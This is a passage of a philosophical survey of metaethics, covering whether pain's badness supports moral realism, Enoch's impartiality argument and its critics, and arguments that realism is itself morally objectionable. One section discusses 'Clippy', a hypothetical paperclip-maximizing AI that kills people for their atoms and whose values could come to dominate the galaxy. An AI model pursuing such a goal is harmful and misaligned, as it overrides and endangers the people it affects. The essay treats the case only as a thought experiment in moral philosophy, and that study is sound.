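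Skarsaune uses this to answer the evolutionary argument. Natural selection made nourishing food pleasant and injuries painful, and so caused people to value nourishing food and avoid injury. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the one who has it, evolution produced the goods and evils together with our attitudes to them, so our ancestors did not have to detect anything. Many people have managed to reject the evolved tendencies unrelated to pleasure and pain, such as returning harm for harm and favouring one's own group.

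This assumes that pain is bad, which might seem to beg the question. Skarsaune replies that if pain isn't bad, most of what we believe about value is false anyway, including that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic than without. So the fact that realism would make us badly wrong in that case is no objection to it. Skarsaune has shown that a realist can consistently believe in both evolution and the badness of pain, but not that anyone should be a realist about pain's badness. Once the dislike is part of the pain, a subjectivist can use the dislike alone to explain why pain is bad for the sufferer.

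The two explanations give different answers only in unusual cases. One such case is a penitent who hates the sting of the whip but believes, after reflecting as fully as he can, that he should welcome it for its own sake and not only for the good of his soul. A realist can say that the sting still counts against whipping himself. On the constructivist view Street describes, it counts against it only if he would judge that it does after reflection. Both answers have some appeal, and it would be rash to base a theory of value on either.

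### Korsgaard's alarm and Rawlette's feeling

Nagel and Parfit took it for granted that pain gives people a reason to avoid it. Christine Korsgaard thought this was slightly wrong, and in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she proposed that pain is the perception of a reason.

Korsgaard holds that a sensation is painful because of the urge to fight it. She notes that pain is easier to bear when one relaxes and stops fighting, and that if painfulness were a particular type of sensation, it would be hard to see what a burn has in common with grief or disappointment. In her view, animals by nature try to keep themselves alive and in good condition, and pain is how they notice that something threatens this. An animal's pain is thus its perception of a reason to change its situation. Korsgaard also thinks that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, and that someone who hears a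 person or an animal cry out can't treat it as mere noise.

If Korsgaard is right, the neighbours can tell the man that the dog's cries express a reason and that he has heard it. They don't need facts about value that are independent of every standpoint, because the reason comes from the dog's standpoint. But hearing that the dog has a reason is different from having one, and a callous man who understands the cries may deny that they are addressed to him. He refuses to move from the dog's having a reason to his having one, and critics reject a very similar step in Nagel.

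Korsgaard's account also has trouble with pain that doesn't signal a threat. Some people feel severe pain in a limb they have lost, or for years after an injury has healed. This pain is often as bad as any other, but if pain only alerted people to a reason, it should be a mere nuisance, like a false fire alarm. She can reply that being in such a state is itself a threat to an animal's well-being. That seems true, but then the pain is a reason to change one's condition, as Nagel thought, and not only the perception of one.

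The American philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argued in *The Feeling of Value* (2016) that the badness of pain is part of the experience itself. She thinks badness is a quality people feel, as redness is a quality they see. In her view, a severe pain feels like something that ought not to be happening, and people get their idea of badness from such experiences.

This would give realists a direct reply to Street. Evolution may explain which injuries hurt, but if feeling a pain already includes feeling its badness, there is no separate judgement for evolution to distort. It would also make objective values less strange, because everyone who has had a toothache would have experienced one. On Rawlette's view, the badness of pain depends on someone feeling it, but not on what anyone thinks about the feeling.

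But people who look for this quality may not find it. In a toothache, they may notice a throbbing and a desperate wish for it to stop, without any further feeling that it ought not to be happening. The cases of patients who no longer mind their pain seem to support this simpler description, since the badness disappears when the minding does. Rawlette can reply that the patients' whole experience has changed, whatever they report about the sensation, and it is hard to know how anyone could settle the question.

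Even if badness is a felt quality, the man hitting the dog with a stick does not feel the badness of the dog's pain. Rawlette replies that badness is the same quality whoever feels it, so a pain that is bad in the dog is bad without qualification. A critic of Nagel will say that the pain is bad only for the dog.

### How people argue about it now

Much of this dispute has moved from journals to the internet, where people trying to decide what to do about suffering argue over whether its badness is objective. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a post that criticises users of the LessWrong forum for being too sure that moral realism is false, uses dinosaurs to argue that it is. Long before anyone had moral beliefs, some dinosaurs tore out the throats of others. It seems obvious that the victims' agony was bad, and it can't have been bad because somebody thought so.

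The example works against the view that pain is bad because human beings disapprove of it, which also troubled Russell. It works less well against Street. Nobody had moral opinions in the Jurassic, but the dying dinosaur had attitudes, since it hated what was happening to it, so she can say that its agony was bad for the dinosaur. An expressivist can go further and condemn the agony outright, just as he can condemn a street of dog-haters. He can also agree with the 82.6% of respondents in the author's small Twitter poll who said that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if nobody thought it was.

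A second argument starts from foolish desires. Someone wants to eat a car, although he knows it will be painful and he won't enjoy it. A four-year-old is willing to endure great agony later to have a triangular biscuit now. If all reasons come from what people want, neither is irrational as long as they know the facts, which seems absurd. So there must be at least one reason that doesn't depend on desire, a reason to avoid one's own suffering. And if I have such a reason, the argument continues, my suffering must be bad, which gives me a moral reason to prevent it.

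The first half of this is Parfit's argument with more colourful examples, and a subjectivist can give the same replies, that the man in the car will hate every mouthful and the child will wish he had settled for a round biscuit. The second half needs more argument, because an egoist can accept that I have a reason to avoid my own agony whatever I want, and still deny that you have any reason to help me. But nobody who accepts the argument can still object, as Mackie did, that reasons independent of desire are too strange to exist.

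Some anti-realists reply that a goal is just a fact about a person, like a birthday, and that it makes no sense to call one goal more justified than another without saying by what standard. Realists answer with an example about belief. Suppose someone expects all emeralds first examined after 2030 to be blue. Every emerald examined so far fits his prediction as well as it fits our prediction that they will be green, and he wants to believe the truth as much as we do. We still think his expectation is unreasonable, and we would have been right to think so in 2025 even if the emeralds later turned out to be blue. So the aim of having true beliefs doesn't by itself determine which beliefs are reasonable. An anti-realist can say that our standards of reasoning are better only when judged by those same standards, but must then accept the drawback that Olson accepted.

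Other anti-realists are much more sympathetic to the claim that suffering is bad. They say that people who suffer themselves want their state to end or change, and that practically everyone agrees that, other things being equal, a world full of torture is worse than one in which people flourish. They will call this a moral fact if that means only that it is universal and uncontroversial. They may devote their lives to reducing suffering, and its badness is one of the commitments they hold without further justification. But they deny that this shows every moral question has a single correct answer. Agreement about torture doesn't settle whether it is wrong to buy meat from factory farms. Someone who thinks morality is about making the world better for all who can suffer will probably say it is wrong, while someone who thinks morality is the terms on which people agree to live together may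 say it isn't. On this view, they are answering different questions, and neither has to be mistaken.

Realists can fairly object that this is too much to require of them. They need only one moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, and they can leave many others vague or undecided. If the badness of suffering is such a truth, realism is correct even if nobody ever settles the question about meat. But the anti-realists are right that universal agreement that suffering is bad doesn't show that it would be bad whatever anyone thought.

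Some people report that they had concluded nothing matters, but that suffering persuaded them otherwise. They noticed that their despair was bad whatever they believed. Hare's Swiss student might have said the same. This powerful experience is good evidence that pain doesn't become harmless when people stop believing in value. But subjectivists never thought it would, because people still hate their despair after giving up their theories.

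### Which of the claims needs realism

I can have a reason to end my own pain even if there are no objective moral facts. A subjectivist will say that I have one because I hate the pain. Even an error theorist about morality can agree that I have a reason, since a reason to take an aspirin isn't a moral reason. But an error theorist who rejects all reasons that don't serve a person's desires has to say that I have this reason only because I want relief.

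The claim that pain is bad for whoever suffers it doesn't need realism either, at least in ordinary cases. A subjectivist can call the beating bad for the dog because the dog hates it, whatever the man or his village thinks. Realists have a simpler account of the penitent and of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, because they don't have to work out which of a person's attitudes count. This is a real advantage, but such people are very rare.

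Realism is much harder to do without if pain is bad from every standpoint, so that even someone who cares about nobody else has a reason to prevent it. A subjectivist can say that the neighbours have a reason to stop the beating, and so does anyone who would care about the dog after thinking it over, but she can't say this of a man who would never care. An expressivist can say that everyone has a reason, whatever they care about, but he is then expressing his own opposition to the man's indifference. Korsgaard can also say that everyone has a reason, if she is right that a creature's reasons are public. Otherwise, only a realist can say that the man is overlooking a reason that already applied to him.

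Pain helps the realist least in showing that one creature's pain gives others a reason to act. It is nearly impossible to doubt that one's own pain is bad. But the man with the stick can accept that his toothache is bad for him, and that the beating is bad for the dog, without accepting that the dog's pain gives him any reason to stop. The neighbours need Nagel's third step to show that it does, and nothing in the experience of pain seems to commit the man to taking that step.

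## Whether a subjectivist must give way in a moral conflict (2010–2026)

The Israeli philosopher David Enoch thinks subjectivists would struggle to justify intervening if the man with the stick kept denying that the dog's pain gives him a reason to stop. In *How Objectivity Matters*, and again in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he argued that if morality depended on people's attitudes, fairness would require the neighbours and the man to settle their conflict by something like tossing a coin. Settling it that way would be wrong, so he concluded that morality does not depend on people's attitudes.

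### Tennis, a film and an experiment

Enoch starts with two friends who want to spend the afternoon together, but one would like to play tennis and the other to see a film. Neither preference matters more just because of whose it is, so they should toss a coin or take turns, and it would be wrong for either to insist. Enoch generalises this into a moral principle he calls Impartiality. When mere preferences or feelings cause a conflict, the people involved should step back from them and look for a solution that treats both sides equally.

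Factual disagreements seem different. *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, by Björnsson and Francén Olinder, gives the example of two people who have to defuse a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, and the other wants to cut the blue one, which would set off the bomb. The person who is right may insist on the red wire, and perhaps she has to.

Now suppose two experimenters have to agree on how to test a drug. One method causes animals serious pain, and the other avoids this but costs slightly more. She thinks it is wrong to cause the pain, while her colleague thinks animal pain doesn't matter morally. Enoch expects readers to agree that she may stand her ground, as with the bomb. Mancuso (2017), in *Enoch's "Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought" Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*, sets out his reasoning in detail, and it comes to this:

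1. Suppose that moral judgements only report preferences, which are on a par with preferring tennis to a film.
2. Then moral conflicts are just conflicts of preference.
3. In a conflict of preference, people should accept an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
4. So in a moral conflict, people should accept an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
5. But in some moral conflicts it is permissible, and perhaps required, to stand one's ground.
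6. So moral judgements do not only report preferences.

Enoch limits the argument to cases in which the disagreement gives the experimenter no reason to doubt her view and insisting won't lead to disaster. He needs only some cases in which people may insist on their moral opinions but would have to compromise if only tastes were at stake.

### From a caricature to real opponents

Enoch calls the view in the first step "Caricaturized Subjectivism" and admits that nobody holds it. A serious subjectivist will say that the experimenter's concern for animals counts for more than a taste for tennis. Enoch agrees that she can say this but asks her to explain why. Everyone already knew that the two conflicts call for different treatment, so saying that moral preferences are special does not explain why they do. A realist can explain the difference by saying that the experimenters disagree about a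 fact and one of them is wrong.

Enoch makes the same demand of expressivists. Like Blackburn's other critics, he suspects that expressivists ultimately explain moral truths by our emotions. If they do, and if one person's emotions matter no more than another's, the experimenter again has no right to insist on hers.

The argument is much weaker in this form. Enoch no longer derives a false moral conclusion from the view he is criticizing, but asks its defenders for an explanation that realists can supposedly give more easily. He accepts that this is not a "knock-down argument" against serious views of this kind and claims only that they lose some plausibility.

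Enoch's argument does not apply to some non-realists. Constructivists such as Korsgaard appeal to commitments that every agent must have, so they can say that the callous experimenter is mistaken by a standard he shares. Error theorists deny that moral judgements report preferences. Faraci (2012) points out in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously* that the argument relies on a moral premise, which an error theorist can't accept. He finds this surprising because Enoch regards error theory as the second-best option after his own.

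Enoch cares about realism for moral reasons. He writes that he would no longer care whether his theory was true if denying objectivity had no objectionable moral consequences and people could deliberate perfectly well without the kind of moral truths he believes in.

### Whether metaethics is morally neutral

Mackie held that one could deny objective values without changing any first-order moral judgement. Enoch thinks his own argument shows that this is false. He borrows a precise meaning of "neutral" from logic. A metaethical theory is neutral if it conservatively extends morality, which means that adding the theory to a set of moral claims never lets anyone derive a moral claim that didn't already follow from the set. A theory of what numbers are should be neutral about arithmetic in this way, leaving ordinary calculations unchanged.

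Caricatured subjectivism fails this test. Impartiality alone does not imply anything about whether the experimenters should toss a coin, because it covers only conflicts of preference. If we add that moral conflicts are conflicts of preference, it follows that the experimenters should toss a coin.

This is a good objection to the view that metaethics could never affect a moral conclusion. But very few claims are neutral in Enoch's sense. "Dogs feel pain", for example, isn't neutral, because adding it to "do not hurt anything that feels pain" yields new moral conclusions. So metaethics may be no less neutral than biology. A subjectivist who rejects Impartiality, or restricts it to matters of taste, can also hold the same views about animals as a realist.

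### Where people need not compromise

Enoch admits that Impartiality has many exceptions. He says it may fail in most conflicts of preference, and that he can't say exactly where it holds. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, think these exceptions weaken his argument more than he realises. If you own two watches and I would like both, you don't owe me one. Someone who wants Syracuse to beat Cornell at lacrosse has no duty to become indifferent when he meets a Cornell supporter.

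Enoch could restrict the principle to people who need to act together, like the two friends. Manne and Sobel reply that this need may then explain why the friends should compromise. Both friends want each other's company more than tennis or a film, so it would be foolish to risk the afternoon by insisting on either activity. The same need can require compromise in a moral dispute. Suppose two people can save a child only by cooperating, but disagree about which of two equally reliable rescues would be slightly better morally. If they can't persuade each other, they should toss a coin and save the child.

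Enoch could instead say that every conflict of preference creates some pressure to be impartial, which other considerations often outweigh. Manne and Sobel report that this is closer to his view. But it is hard to believe that the lacrosse fan is under even slight pressure, and they find no argument that he is.

Manne and Sobel suggest, more simply, that whether people may stand their ground depends on how important it is that they get their way. They test this on pairs of conflicts in which the stakes are equally important but only one conflict is moral. Suppose the two friends decide to volunteer. One thinks it morally better to help an amateur film society, and the other would rather teach tennis to troubled teenagers. Their disagreement is moral but mild, and insisting would be as unreasonable as in the original case.

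In another example, Jack wants to add shrimp to the vegetarian dinners he shares with his wife, Jill. She may refuse whether she thinks eating shrimp is wrong or finds them disgusting, because being able to turn food down matters more than getting to eat everything one likes. Finally, someone might want to spend the afternoon torturing a dog, attracted to it because he agrees it is wrong. His friend, who would rather play tennis, doesn't disagree with him about morality, but she certainly shouldn't toss a coin to decide between them.

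These cases count against Impartiality and against Enoch's claim that his opponents can explain the exceptions only by calling moral preferences special. If importance is the test, a subjectivist can apply it to shrimp, tennis and dogs alike.

A realist can answer that the dog's pain is important as a matter of fact, whatever the friends feel about it. Manne and Sobel leave open whether subjectivists and expressivists are entitled to a notion of importance that goes beyond what matters to particular people. That is a serious question, but the tennis match doesn't help to answer it, and philosophers were already arguing about it when they discussed whether Blackburn could condemn a street full of dog-haters.

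Enoch (2014), in *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously*, replied to these criticisms. According to Mancuso, he holds that the contrast between moral conflicts and conflicts of taste still needs explaining even if it "survives only in a small class of cases". This is fair, since one genuine contrast would be enough. But Mancuso worries that the more cases Enoch sets aside as messy, the more likely he is to be left with the ones that suit his explanation.

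### What impartiality requires

The legal philosopher Emad Atiq rejects Enoch's conception of impartiality. Mancuso reports Atiq's objection that Enoch treats a willingness to set aside one's own desires as part of being impartial, and so favours realism from the start.

A subjectivist can say instead that whether someone is impartial depends on what she wants. When I insist on tennis because I would enjoy it, I put my pleasure ahead of yours. The experimenter who insists on the painless method wants the animals not to suffer, and seeks nothing for herself. She would want this whichever animals they were and whoever else wanted it. She acts on her own desire, but not for the sake of satisfying it, just as a realist who insists on the truth isn't acting for the sake of her own beliefs. So she can refuse to toss the coin without being partial to herself.

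If this is right, the principle in Enoch's third step is false as he states it, and his argument may fail even against the caricatured subjectivist. The reply fits what we ordinarily criticise people for when we call them biased. For example, a judge isn't biased merely because she wants to spare every defendant unnecessary pain.

But it doesn't show that the experimenter is right. Her colleague may be just as impartial if he wants cheap drugs for patients and doesn't care which patients get them. Both may then insist, and each will think the other has the wrong priorities. To say more, the subjectivist has to argue about animals, as the realist does.

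### Attitudes unlike a taste for tennis

In *On Standing One's Ground* (2014), Neil Sinclair accepts that it is wrong to insist on mere preferences, but denies that expressivism turns moral conflicts into conflicts of mere preference. He thinks Enoch overlooked a psychological difference between moral attitudes and mere preferences, which an expressivist can describe without first saying which deserves more weight.

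He describes "serious negotiating concerns". A concern is serious if a person endorses it on reflection, resists giving it up and regards it as very important. It is negotiating if she hopes others will come to share it and is inclined to try to persuade them. An environmentalist's wish to preserve wilderness is usually a concern of this kind, unlike a wish to see a particular film. Blackburn had described moral attitudes in much the same way.

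Sinclair then argues that people may sometimes refuse to give way over such concerns even if no fact settles the matter. Suppose two countries claim an island in the river between them, and the island is central to both national stories. Neither has the better claim, but it seems wrong to demand that they toss a coin. By holding out, they may also gain time to find a better solution, such as joint sovereignty. The experimenters might similarly come up with a painless test that costs no more.

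This undermines the second step of Enoch's argument as it applies to expressivists. But it also permits the callous experimenter to refuse to compromise, if he is deeply committed to cheap research. Enoch would presumably say that she has a justification that he lacks. It also seems odd that the importance of her concern to her is what permits her to insist. She would more naturally say that she insists because the animals will be in agony. An expressivist can say this too, as a moral claim of his own, and it is a better reason than the depth of anyone's feelings.

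Björnsson and Francén Olinder's explanation avoids this oddity. They suggest that to think an act right is to think it takes proper account of everybody's interests and preferences. Someone who insists on tennis hasn't taken proper account of her friend's preferences. But the experimenter's judgement is already a verdict on how much the interests of patients, researchers and animals should count. If she now had to count that verdict as just one more preference, alongside her colleague's, she would be giving up the weighing she had just done.

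Björnsson and Francén Olinder think expressivists can readily explain why people treat moral attitudes differently from tastes. If the function of moral attitudes is to help people cooperate, we should expect people to favour compromise when their tastes conflict, but to resist treating the attitudes that regulate compromise as just more tastes. Relativists can say something similar about the standards they use to judge people. Björnsson and Francén Olinder therefore grant that moral conflicts differ from conflicts over tennis, but they deny that only realists can explain the difference and remain "unconvinced" by Enoch's argument.

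Their account better explains what the experimenter is doing than Sinclair's does, though she and her colleague can both claim to have weighed everything properly. It also assumes that moral judgements always take everyone into account, but some codes that people have called moralities do not.

### Whether the argument survives

The argument probably refutes the view that moral attitudes are on a par with tastes in entertainment, unless Atiq is right about impartiality. It has little force left against serious subjectivists and expressivists, who have several explanations of why moral conflicts are different and need only one of them to work. Faraci adds that, against quasi-realists like Blackburn, Enoch comes close to restating their view and insisting that they can't have what they say they have.

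Enoch's explanation is also less simple than it looks. Mancuso cites an example from the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, in which people disagree about whether the law should ban fox hunting. If neither side can persuade the other, it seems right to put the matter to a vote, even though everyone knows the vote may produce the morally worse result. A realist who thinks there is a moral fact about fox hunting should apparently agree to the vote too. So a moral fact doesn't by itself entitle people to insist on their view. They also need to know what is at stake, what others have a right to decide and how bad it would be to lose, and a subjectivist can take all of these into account.

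An anti-realist could accept the conclusion about the coin. *Robust realism* (2026), a university handout on Enoch, notes that a determined anti-realist may revise her moral views in light of her metaethics. This would be consistent, but few people are more certain of any metaethical theory than they are that one shouldn't gamble with a dog's agony. If subjectivism required the gamble, that would be a good reason to reject it, so it matters that the replies show it doesn't.

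### Tan on holding others to a standard

Enoch's critics show that a subjectivist may refuse to give way. But Seow Hon Tan, a legal scholar in Singapore, argues in *The problems with moral subjectivism* (2017) that a subjectivist cannot consistently hold other people to her own standards, because holding someone to a standard that doesn't depend on that person's own beliefs means giving up subjectivism. Tan counts cultural relativists and many expressivists as subjectivists.

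Her main example involves two neighbouring countries whose governments are both cultural relativists. Country A's government plans to kill a racial minority that the country's culture regards as subhuman. The same race is the majority in Country B, whose government wants to intervene. If A tells B to respect its culture, B can reply that, on A's own theory, A's norms don't bind B. A might answer that each government may define rights only within its own borders, but then A expects B to accept that rule regardless of B's culture. Tan concludes that neither can answer the other without appealing to a standard above both cultures, and that moral dialogue breaks down.

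Tan is right about A's defence, which repeats the mistake Williams found in popular relativism. She makes the same point about individuals. If a subjectivist tells a realist "you have no right to criticise me, because morality is subjective", he is trying to hold her to a rule that, on his own theory, is only his.

But B's position is much better than A's. As an appraiser relativist, B can condemn the killing by B's own standards, and Tan acknowledges that B can step in to do what it thinks right. B can't show that A is making a mistake by A's own standards, if A's culture really is as Tan describes it. Tan seems to confuse where a standard comes from with whom it applies to. A teacher can make up her own marking scheme and still apply it to every pupil.

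Expressivists can put this more directly. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, considers a version of expressivism on which calling charity good expresses a plan for anyone in certain situations, not only for the speaker. Two people with incompatible plans of this kind can't settle the matter by each saying "true for me," as they could if they were sitting on opposite sides of a table and disagreeing about whether the salt is to the right of the pepper. Their difference in point of view is itself the conflict. Someone with such a plan holds other people to a standard simply by having it.

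Tan also argues against subjectivists who appeal to autonomy. If everybody may do as they please, she says, everyone is equally worthless, because anyone may do anything to them. If there are limits, such as a rule against injuring others, she says the subjectivist has accepted an elaborate moral law and is therefore a realist. The first half is a good reply to people who infer from subjectivism that everything is permitted. The second half doesn't follow, because a subjectivist can accept an elaborate moral law and still think that human attitudes make it binding.

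The breakdown of dialogue is a more serious worry, but it can happen to realists too. Two realists with conflicting intuitions about animals may run out of things to say, as Moore and Sidgwick did about beauty. Tan can fairly reply that they would at least agree that one of them is wrong, which gives each a reason to keep listening. A subjectivist also has a reason to keep listening, because she may have the facts wrong or may find that she cares about something she had overlooked. This is enough for most disputes, but not for a dispute with someone who has made no factual mistake and shares none of her values.

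### Clippy

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have imagined an AI called Clippy, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't confused, and no amount of reflection would make it care about happiness or suffering. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people should treat agents whose values differ this much from theirs.

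Suppose Clippy starts killing people for the atoms in their bodies. Carlsmith thinks people may then fight it, as they may fight a burglar trying to murder them or an invading army. A subjectivist can agree without first proving to Clippy that it has overlooked a reason. Clippy resembles Harman's visitors from space, whom he thought we could repel as enemies but not reproach.

It would be different if Clippy were peaceful. To separate its strange values from the threat it poses, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their gardens. This is none of other people's business, even if they may think it a waste of money. Carlsmith also thinks that someone who woke up among powerful but peaceful aliens who made nothing but paperclips, with nobody suffering, should mostly leave them alone, even if strong enough to take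 over their factories and use them for something better.

Carlsmith wants people to go beyond bargaining and give what others want some weight for its own sake. Two agents who want different things can often gain by making a deal, and secure boundaries spare both of them the losses of fighting. But when one becomes strong enough to take everything, it may have nothing left to gain from the deal, which was also the weakness of Gauthier's contract. If it gave weight to what the other wants, it would hold back even then. Carlsmith doesn't want people to give every preference equal weight, since a sadist's wish to torture would then count as well.

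Bargaining fits best where neither side has a prior claim. If a subjectivist and Clippy both want an empty planet, Enoch's principle suggests they should split it or toss a coin, which doesn't sound absurd in this case. Carlsmith imagines a case with larger stakes, in which the paperclip-lovers, by working hard and trading honestly, become rich enough to decide what happens to most of the galaxies. He would regard a universe full of paperclips as a catastrophic waste, but he would treat this as competition for unclaimed land, which does not justify the violence that an invasion would.

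Carlsmith's argument doesn't require belief in objective moral facts. He appeals to human values and the liberal tradition, and he admits that they aren't a neutral standard. A subjectivist who cares about living peacefully with others therefore has a reason to respect a peaceful Clippy, while one who cares only about happiness may not. Realists can disagree in the same way, because even if paperclips were objectively worthless, that wouldn't settle whether anyone may seize Clippy's factories.

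It is also unclear whether Clippy has moral status. If it has no feelings, it may have only social standing, as a company does. Carlsmith is open to respecting even an AI that isn't conscious, partly because he doubts that our present idea of consciousness is clear enough to be given so much moral weight. His caution is reasonable, but it goes well beyond the case for the dog, which doesn't rely on the dog's preferences about the future of the galaxies.

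The man with the stick might appeal to this kind of tolerance. He could say that the dog and the garden are his, and that the neighbours put up with stranger hobbies. Carlsmith's tolerance extends to stacking paperclips, which harms no one, but not to using a garden as a torture chamber, because someone else is suffering there. If the man replies that dogs don't count as "someone else", the subjectivist and the realist will both have to argue with him about whether they do.

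## Whether belief in objective moral facts is itself a moral fault (2016–2026)

Enoch thinks crude subjectivism would make people gamble with an animal's agony. Other realists have made harsher accusations. Derek Parfit said that opponents such as Bernard Williams had accepted nihilism. The idea that rejecting realism is somehow offensive is so familiar that philosophers joke about it, as Max Khan Hayward notes in *Immoral realism* (2019). But Hayward and Melis Erdur argue that realism itself is morally objectionable.

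### The wrong kind of reason

Erdur, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* (2016), points out that people can judge correctly that an act is wrong or permissible and still be badly mistaken about why. Suppose someone shoots an attacker in self-defence, and a bystander says the shooter did nothing wrong, because it was a Tuesday and everything is permitted on Tuesdays. The verdict may be correct, but nobody would trust the bystander's moral judgement.

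We can keep asking why. The shooting was permissible because it was self-defence, and a Kantian may add that self-defence matters because everyone could act on the same principle. If someone asks why that matters, Erdur thinks realism and anti-realism offer competing final answers. For the realist, an independent reality makes it so, while for the anti-realist our own judgements do. (She sets error theory aside.) Her argument is then roughly this:

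1. Realists hold that wrong acts are wrong ultimately because an independent reality makes them wrong.
2. This is a claim about why acts are wrong, so it is a moral claim.
3. But genocide is wrong ultimately because of the suffering and loss it involves.
4. So realists are making a moral mistake.

Realists often ask their opponents whether genocide would be all right if most people approved of it. Erdur takes this as asking what approval has to do with the matter, and she asks realists a similar question. If genocide caused all the same suffering, but no independent moral fact made it wrong, would it be all right? A realist may object that the question makes no sense because moral facts exist necessarily. Erdur replies by imagining someone who believes that genocide is wrong because 2 plus 2 equals 4. The sum is necessarily true, but it is still an absurd reason. She rejects anti-realism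 for also giving an irrelevant reason, and recommends that people end their justifications with the strongest reason they have, which for genocide is the suffering.

Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, replies that Erdur confuses two senses of "why". He imagines Moses asking Newton why an object has stayed at rest. Newton says that no force has acted on it, and cites the law of inertia. If Moses then asks why that law makes a difference, and Newton says "because an independent reality dictates it", Newton has only said that he is a realist about physics and has added nothing to the physics. Likewise, a moral realist thinks that genocide is wrong because of the suffering. When she adds that this is a fact whatever anyone thinks, she isn't offering a competing explanation of why genocide is wrong.

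This seems right. The realist neighbour climbs the fence because the dog is in pain, and if someone asked her what was wrong with the beating, she would say that it hurts the dog. Erdur could insist, as Dworkin did, that claims about objectivity are moral claims. But Dworkin was a realist, so that view isn't enough to make realism a mistake.

Blanchard's distinction also helps subjectivists, who can say that the beating is wrong because it hurts, and that attitudes are relevant only to what wrongness is. But they still have a difficulty that realists don't, because everyone on a street really could come to approve of beating dogs, and some subjectivists would then have to say that beating dogs was permissible there. Erdur's question to realists describes no possible situation in which realism gives a wrong verdict.

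### The moral telegraph

In *Moral Realism and the Incompletability of Morality* (2018), Erdur made a different complaint, that realism encourages moral laziness. She imagines a telegraph from the "moral realm" that instantly delivers the correct answer to any moral question. If a man asked you for money, you could find out whether to help without even looking at him. Erdur thinks realists would have to regard this as heaven, since they say the aim of moral inquiry is to find moral truths. She thinks it would leave out the most important part of morality, being awake to life and to other people. She says moral reflection should be like a real conversation, in which you aren't supposed to know beforehand what the other person will say.

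Erdur doubts that a realist could also value attention, because someone who already has the right answer has no reason to go on looking. Most realists allow that some moral questions have no objective answer, and they could recommend attention for those. But they also say that moral questions are worth so much effort because they have objective answers, so they would be recommending attention only for the trivial questions.

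Weltman, in *On the Alleged Laziness of Moral Realists* (2020), replies that if it is wrong to act on a moral answer without thinking for oneself, that is itself a moral truth, and anyone who asked the telegraph about it would be told so. Suppose I ask whether to lie to a friend, intending simply to follow the answer. The answer should be that lying and telling the truth would both be wrong, because I would be doing either without having thought about it. Realism is a view about what moral truths are, and it doesn't imply that every way of learning them is acceptable. For example, a realist can refuse to try a new torture device on somebody to find out whether it is wrong.

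Justin Horn independently made a similar reply, as Weltman acknowledges, and also questioned whether moral success always requires this kind of attention. His doubt is reasonable, since most people would want you to use the telegraph if you had three seconds to decide whether to kill one person to save several others. Weltman adds that Erdur's complaint would apply equally to relativists, who could have a telegraph that reported their society's standards.

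Erdur's argument therefore gives no particular reason to reject realism. It is a better criticism of people who treat their own convictions as if they could not be mistaken. Some realists do this, but realism gives them a reason not to, since it implies that they could be wrong.

### Hayward's argument about partners

Hayward's argument is harder to answer. He aims it at non-naturalists, who believe that moral facts are not natural facts and that they cause nothing.

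Hayward starts from the fact that we judge people partly by what would change their minds. If a man would stop caring about his partner on finding that she had deceived him for five years, few people would blame him. If he would stop caring because she had put on weight, he is a bad partner, even if she never does. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Non-naturalists believe that things matter only if there are non-natural moral facts. Parfit wrote that if there were no such truths, "nothing would matter".
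2. Such facts do not depend on what anyone thinks and make no difference to anything we experience. So we could be wrong about them while being right about every natural fact.
3. A non-naturalist must therefore grant that her partner might not matter, even if she is right about her partner's pain, their history together and the promises they have made.
4. It would betray her partner to make her commitment conditional on something like that.
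5. So in believing non-naturalism, she accepts something immoral.

He compares her to a baseball fan who sincerely believes that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight, and to Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks that everything is permitted if God is dead. If the Mets lost or God were dead, the people around them would still have the same needs and pains.

The non-naturalist may say that her partner has nothing to fear, because moral facts exist necessarily. Hayward answers that we judge people's attitudes even to impossible cases. Unicorns with magical powers can't exist, but someone prepared to torture one has a brutish mind. Besides, the non-naturalist could come to believe she had been wrong about moral facts, as other philosophers have, and she ought to have some idea what she would do then.

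She may also say that "I ought to comfort my partner" states a non-natural fact. It would then follow trivially that she has no such duty if there are no such facts. Hayward, following Shamik Dasgupta, thinks this is unfair. She can believe in such facts, but before she calls them facts about what she ought to do, she has to show that they are the sort of thing her duty to her partner could depend on.

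### What the dog could complain of

The same reasoning applies to the dog. If the realist neighbour is a non-naturalist, she has to grant that the dog might yelp, bleed and hate every blow exactly as it does now without its suffering giving anyone a reason to help. Hayward would presumably say that it is shameful to make one's concern for a suffering animal depend on whether there is such a reason.

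"Betrayal" is a less natural word here than in the partner's case, because the neighbour has promised the dog nothing. It is also harder to see how her belief could wrong the dog. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that people can wrong one another by what they believe, and mention the hurt people feel when those they love believe the worst of them. A partner might be hurt in this way by learning that her importance depends on a theory, but a dog can't be. The neighbour also believes nothing bad about the dog, since she thinks it matters.

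But the dog would have a serious complaint, or somebody could make one on its behalf, if she were actually prepared to leave it to be beaten. So we need to know whether her belief makes her prepared to do that.

### Conditional belief and conditional care

Enoch thinks it doesn't. *Kowtowing to a Non-natural Realm* summarises his reply that the conditional belief is "junk knowledge", an "if… then" statement that a person can know but can't use to learn anything new. Suppose I think all thoughts need a brain. I then have to believe that if I have no brain, I have no thoughts. But if a surgeon opened my skull and found it empty, I would infer that thoughts don't need a brain, not that I had never had a thought.

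Similarly, the neighbour has to believe that if there are no non-natural facts, the beating isn't wrong. If somebody convinced her that there are none, she could give up her theory of wrongness and keep trying to stop the beating. That would be reasonable, because she is much more certain that the beating is wrong than she is of any theory of wrongness.

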